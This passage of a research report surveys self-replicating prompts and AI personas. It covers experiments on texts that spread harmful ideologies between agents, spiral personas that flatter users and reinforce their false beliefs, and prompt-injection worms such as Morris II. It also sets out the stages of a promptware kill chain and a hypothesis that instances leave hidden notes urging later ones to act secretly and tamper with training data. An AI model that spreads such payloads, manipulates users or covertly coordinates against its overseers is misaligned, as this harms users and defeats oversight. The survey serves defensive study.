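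These frequencies don't rule out that the themes help texts spread, because a theme already present in 96% of new texts has almost no room to become more common. To test the effect directly, the researchers took texts from the coding team, which ran Gemini 3 Flash, and compared the originals with versions that had the themes removed and versions rewritten around two of the themes. Both kinds of rewriting reduced the spread, but removing the themes usually reduced it more, especially for harmful ideologies. The versions rewritten around two themes served as a control, showing that some of the loss comes from altering a text that a search had already optimised.

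On the chains, versions without the themes also did worse on average, though one did better than its original. When the researchers ran new searches and told the model to avoid the themes, they still found some texts that spread well. They conclude that the themes help somewhat but aren't necessary. They suggest that the themes may make a harmful idea easier for an agent to accept or remind it to contact others.

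To test the second possibility, they used two openly available models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B. They recorded each model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, under prompts that contained the themes and under plain prompts with the same belief and the same goal of spreading it. The average difference between the two sets of recordings gave them a direction that should represent the themes. They then added this direction to the activity of models that had been given some passion or belief, asked the models what they wanted to do, and counted how often they messaged another agent.

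With the added direction, both models sent messages substantially more often. The effect grew as the researchers increased the direction's strength, until Gemma's output became incoherent. In one example, a Gemma agent with a love of books offered to compile a list of recommendations, but with the added direction it wrote to another agent to recommend a novel.

The result could have other explanations. As the researchers point out, the themed prompts may have called for spreading more strongly than the plain ones, and the direction would then partly represent that difference. Messaging was also the agents' only tool, so anything that made them more inclined to use tools would have had the same effect. The experiment also measured only whether an agent sent a message, not whether the recipient adopted anything.

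The table is the most relevant result for spiral personas. If different models produce this language on their own, finding it in two dyads is weak evidence that one dyad got it from the other. The comparison is inexact because Kimi had instructions to write something that spreads, which most ChatGPT users presumably never asked for, and because spirals are not among the six themes.

### When GPT-4o went away

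OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, then brought it back a few days later after users campaigned for its return. The withdrawal was an unplanned test of whether the personas could persist without the model most of them had come from.

Lopez saw activity drop noticeably that month. Many users grieved as if a friend or partner had died, and some gradually went back to posting about their old interests. But new cases kept appearing, and she thought the total was still growing, though more slowly. The drop suggests that many personas depended on GPT-4o, but the effect of losing the model is hard to separate from other causes, because it was gone for only a few days and interest may already have been fading. Lopez published in September, too early to see how many dyads would last.

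The seeds that worked on GPT-5 show that a similar character could appear without GPT-4o. A specific persona could also move between models, by one commenter's account. This person had been through a months-long altered state with a persona and later agreed that it resembled mania. They had condensed the persona into a short text, which they said restored it on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi as well as on ChatGPT. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, tended to fall out of character.

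A spore is a file that can last indefinitely, and several companies' models could produce the persona. But the persona also needs a user who wants it back, and the August lull suggests that users often stop wanting it while the file and a suitable model are still available. For someone attached to the way GPT-4o talked, the same name and memories on another model may not have been enough.

Personas might also persist through training data. Lopez reports that many of the manifestos were openly meant to reach the next generation of models. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that an idea can persist this way without being widespread. Its example is an eye condition that academics invented in 2024 and described in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots later presented the condition to users as real. But learning a false fact is different from learning to play a character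 unprompted. A persona that spread through training data would also no longer be an input-borne replicator, because the copy would be in the model's weights.

### Whether "parasitic" is the right word

Lopez calls a spiral persona a parasite only if it harms its user as well as getting itself spread, whether or not the harm is intentional. She thinks most of them meet this definition, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs and an inflated sense of importance. When a commenter asked for data, she replied that this was her own assessment, conceded that she might have overstated it and edited the post.

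*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) contains examples of such reinforcement. In one, a user brought articles and other people's accounts as evidence against what the chatbot had said about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something hidden. Chatbots can clearly do this kind of harm, but logs of delusional conversations can't show how often it happens in ordinary user-chatbot pairs.

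The commenter nostalgebraist objected that Lopez wrote a lot about the personas' texts and very little about what the users believe. In nostalgebraist's view, someone who thinks a sentient being is in trouble and has asked for help will naturally post strange texts on its behalf. If they are wrong about the facts, they are acting out of misguided altruism, but still voluntarily, unlike the typical host of a parasite. The commenter compared the post to an account of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions that Christians think it is true.

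Lopez answered that the user's motives don't affect whether the persona is a parasite. She argued that an ant infected with the cordyceps fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. She agreed that many users act from kindness or curiosity, but thought the persona's flattery also motivated them.

The two views are largely compatible. Sympathy explains why a user makes the copy, and a text that arouses sympathy will get more copies whether or not anyone is suffering. But nostalgebraist is right that the analogy can't predict which texts will spread without an account of what moves people to share them. Whether most dyads are harmful is a separate question, and answering it would require interviews with users, including those who never posted. Lopez agreed that interviews would help.

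*Persona Parasitology*, a 2026 essay, extends the parasite analogy and draws predictions from it. It argues that the parasite is the pattern of information that passes through models and people, and that the persona is only a symptom. On this view, a persona could be sincere and kind while the pattern behind it does harm. The essay predicts that the amount of harm depends on how the pattern spreads.

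| Route | What the user has to do | Predicted harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Long private relationship | Keep coming back | Low |
| Posts on Reddit or Discord | Stay well enough to post | Higher |
| Text that enters training data | Upload it once | Potentially the highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | Unclear, but nothing selects against it |

The essay derives four predictions from this. Personas should split into strains that specialise in different routes. Habits that help them spread, such as asking for continuity, should last longer than decoration such as spirals. If companies start suppressing the personas, subtler ones should appear within months. Cases should divide into mild and severe, with fewer in between. The essay's test of the first prediction is whether the personas still look uniform in late 2026. If they do, selection was probably weak, or a small population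 may have gone through too few generations for strains to form.

All of this requires variation that one persona can pass on to the next. If a seed only triggers a character that the model already had, changing the seed will seldom change the character, so selection will have little effect on the personas. The wording of seeds could still evolve, as the wording of chain letters does, but the personas would change mainly when companies changed their models. The essay says in a footnote that prions may be the better analogy, but does not discuss how this would weaken its predictions.

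There is little evidence so far on whether the predictions have come true. In August 2026, *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* still described the spiral as the central image in communities concerned with AI sentience. The paper cites Lopez's 2025 post for this, so the description isn't even weak evidence against the idea that such decoration soon gives way to something else.

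## Other ways of classifying these replicators

Classifying replicators by what they carry groups a spiral persona that people paste from chat to chat with a Crustafarian identity that a script writes into an agent's files. Someone who wants to stop them might prefer to put them in separate groups, because blocking an install script doesn't stop people from copying text by hand. There are several other classifications, most of which security researchers built to describe attacks.

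### A single entry in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains widely used catalogues of cyberattack methods. One of these, *ATLAS* (2026), covers attacks on AI systems. It lists tactics, which are attackers' goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. Each technique has an identifier, so different companies can use the same label for the same attack.

MITRE's ATLAS lists self-copying as technique AML.T0061, *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*, and defines it as a prompt injection designed to make a model reproduce the prompt in its output, so that the prompt can spread to other models and persist on the system. Attackers typically pair it with other instructions, such as a jailbreak or an order to leak data. ATLAS therefore treats the copying and the carried content as separate techniques and describes an attack by listing the techniques it combines. *Morris II Worm*,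 a case record on PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS data, divides the worm into seven steps and lists seven techniques.

Because the model's output has to contain the prompt, the definition leaves out the Agent Smith picture, which only ordinary software copied.

PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication* lists the technique under the tactic Persistence, or keeping a foothold in a system. Since October 2025, ATLAS has also had the tactic Lateral Movement, for getting from one system into others. Morris II does both, because the retrieval store keeps it in one mailbox and the model's output carries it to the next. If PromptRiskDB's listing is current, readers who look under Lateral Movement for ways that attacks spread won't find self-replication.

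### Three independent dimensions

In *Prompt Injection 2.0*, McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) classify each attack by how it arrives, what form it takes and how it spreads or persists. They work for Preamble, a company that sells protection against prompt injection. Their scheme works well for the two Morris II worms, which both arrive by email and spread between assistants but differ in form, since one is text and the other is an image.

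The classes that cover spreading are less clear. In *recursive injection*, an attack makes a system generate further prompts that compromise it more deeply, possibly with lasting changes to its instructions. This need not involve a second system. *Autonomous propagation* includes multi-agent infection, such as Prompt Infection, and AI worms, such as Morris II. McHugh and colleagues describe multi-agent infection as spreading through messages between agents, and AI worms as crossing system boundaries without user interaction. AgentWorm fits both descriptions, because it travels in messages between agents that belong to different people.

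### Spread as one stage of an attack

A kill chain divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for a way to interrupt each one. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, apply the idea to what they call promptware, meaning prompts engineered to behave like malware. Their co-authors are the security expert Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi, who also worked on Morris II. The chain has seven stages:

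1. **Initial access:** the attacker's instructions enter the model's context window.
2. **Privilege escalation:** a jailbreak gets the model to do what it would otherwise refuse.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the prompt has the model look for useful files, tools and accounts.
4. **Persistence:** the instructions survive the end of the session.
5. **Command and control:** the compromised system fetches new orders from the attacker.
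6. **Lateral movement:** the attack reaches other agents, applications or users.
7. **Actions on objective:** the system does the intended harm.

Attackers can skip or merge stages, and Brodt and colleagues offer the chain as a "tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy".

In the fourth stage, some stored instructions take effect only when a search retrieves them, as in Morris II, while others load into every session, as text in SOUL.md does. In the experiments on mind viruses, texts that loaded into every session spread far better than those in ordinary files.

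Lateral movement covers much more than self-copying. For example, a hijacked assistant may open another application on the same phone. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and 11 of them involved lateral movement. Judging by their descriptions, only four of the 11 involved a self-copying prompt: Morris II, Prompt Infection, an attack on ChatGPT called ZombieAgent, and AgentHopper, which spread between coding assistants through code repositories.

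Lateral movement can be classified by the boundary it crosses, the channel it uses or the mechanism behind it. Brodt and colleagues say they classify it by boundary, but their table labels Morris II and ZombieAgent by mechanism ("self-replication"), Prompt Infection by boundary ("cross-agent") and AgentHopper by channel (git, the software that manages code repositories). A reader who searched the table for "self-replication" would therefore find only two of these four self-copying attacks.

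### Sorting by how the copy is made

Papadopoulos and colleagues write that the earlier cases differ mainly in how replication happens. They list replication through storage software, strings that force a model to repeat them, persuasion, subliminal influence (as in the lion experiment), and contaminated installation instructions (as in AgentWorm).

This scheme ignores harm and intent, so it can group a text about whales with one that deletes files. Its main problem is that a single cycle can involve several copiers. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the copying in worms that use retrieval stores to the storage software, but in Morris II the model also has to make a copy at every hop. The scheme works better when applied to each copying step instead of the whole replicator.

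### Values that spread during deployment

Mallen (2025), in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, starts from a change in behaviour instead of a text. The post is about a company that runs many instances of one model with a shared long-term memory.

If a few instances come to want lasting influence over what happens, they have a reason to write notes that lead later instances to want the same thing. An instance that only wants to finish its current task has no such reason. Values that include a desire for lasting influence could therefore become more common during deployment even if they were rare at the start, and Mallen thinks many of them would be dangerous. In one example, an instance that dislikes how the company treats AI systems leaves a note that people can't read, urging later instances to work secretly to improve that treatment. Later instances might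 eventually care enough about this to tamper with the training data of future models.

Tests before release could miss this, because the model would behave well at that point. Testers could build an equally large set of artificial notes, but they couldn't easily reproduce the long process by which some notes survived and shaped later ones.

Mallen's argument mainly covers memes. It can also cover a persona or a bias that changes what later instances value, since Mallen allows for unintentional spread. It doesn't cover a payload or jailbreak that leaves the agent's values unchanged. Mallen also includes values that spread when a company keeps training the model on its own recent work, but these don't spread through the model's inputs.

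Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear examples. A commenter thought it was small, arguing that selection among written notes is weaker and more benign than selection during training. The commenter argued that a model that doesn't seek power when training ends is unlikely to start because of notes, and that sloppy work or cheating on tasks would spread first. The commenter also doubted that even a hostile search could find notes that turn current models into schemers, which pursue their own aims while appearing to cooperate. Mallen replied that a model's work in deployment still matters after the session ends, so long-term plans come more naturally there than in training.

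Later searches by Papadopoulos and colleagues give each side some support. They found texts that spread harmful ideologies along chains of Gemini 3 Flash agents, but none that did so among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, so such texts may be easier to find than the commenter expected, at least for some models. But an agent that openly preaches AI supremacy isn't scheming. The researchers had also planted the ideology in the first agent, so the experiments don't show that a model would develop such values by itself.

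### Three hard cases

The table applies each classification to three cases that are hard to sort: the text that persuaded agents to delete a user's files; the Crustafarian identity, which a script installed; and the preference for lions, which spread through talk about a number, without any text about lions.

| Classification | File deletion by persuasion | Persona installed by script | Preference for lions |
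|---|---|---|---|
| Carried content | Payload | Persona, though the post also carried a meme and a payload | No place |
| ATLAS | Self-replication, plus Impact for the deletion | Possibly self-replication for the post, Persistence for the installation | No clear place |
| *Prompt Injection 2.0* | Multi-agent infection or AI worm | Recursive injection or AI worm | Multi-agent infection for the number, no place for the preference |
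| Promptware kill chain | Persistence, lateral movement and action on objective | Persistence, with little lateral movement | Lateral movement without a harmful objective |
| Copying mechanism | Persuasion | Persuasion to run the script, then the script | Subliminal influence |
| Mallen's argument | No place | Partly covered, if the persona changes the agent's values | Partly covered, but the bias faded |

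The deletion text is the easiest to classify under the security schemes, because agents mostly copied it word for word and it did obvious harm. A reworded payload would be harder to classify under MITRE's ATLAS. One surviving version of the cryptocurrency text shared almost no wording with the original, and it is unclear under MITRE's definition whether a model that writes such a version has replicated the prompt.

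Several schemes classify the installed persona in two ways because its installation has two steps. An agent or its owner decides to run a command, and the script then writes the identity into the agent's files. The kill chain fits this case best because it divides an attack into stages. It can also show where the spread stalled, since the persona persisted in the agent's files but few agents went on to post the installation command.

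Only the copying scheme has a class for the preference for lions, and even that classification is incomplete, because the preference spread subliminally but the number spread because the opening request told agents to mention it. The security schemes' lack of a suitable class matters little while the bias concerns animals. But if agents passed on a preference for one supplier's products in the same way, a company might well want to report it, and those schemes would have no good label for it.

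### Which classification to use

The kill chain is the most useful scheme for finding where a defender can stop an attack. Brodt and colleagues advise defenders to assume that malicious instructions will get in and to limit what can happen next. An assistant that can't send messages or write to shared files, for example, offers few routes for lateral movement.

Brodt and colleagues' review also shows that few defences target spread. It lists three against lateral movement, and only one, the kind of detector proposed for Morris II, deals with spread between different users' systems. They rate this detector as easy to install but hard to keep up to date, and it acts only after the first infection.

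The kill chain is less helpful for choosing a defence against a particular replicator, because the right defence depends on the copier. A warning in the system prompt stopped agents from persuading each other to spread the action texts, but it couldn't stop software from forwarding an image. A sandbox keeps an agent's edits away from its real identity file, but it doesn't stop a person from copying and pasting a prompt. For values that spread through shared memory, Mallen suggests having an instance without memories monitor the system, and watching for notes that other instances refer to unusually often.

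An incident investigator can use ATLAS for labels that other organisations recognise and the kill chain to put events in order. Neither shows whether one system infected another. The copying mechanism is more useful for that because it indicates which records to check: the retrieval store's log, the model's outputs or the commands the agent ran. Without such records, the m/askmoltys posts on Moltbook could look like self-replication, although one person was probably behind most of them.

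The security schemes are of little use for studying cultural spread because they assume an attacker and a harmful aim. The agents that took up whale conservation had no attacker's goal and no victim, but a researcher studying cultural spread would want to examine how they retold the idea. For this purpose, it is more useful to record the content and the copying mechanism together at every hop, since a single label for the whole chain would hide changes like the one that turned AI supremacy into an offer of help. Mallen's argument is also a reason to count the agents that have a disposition over time, because a disposition can pass from one agent to the next and still become rarer in the population.
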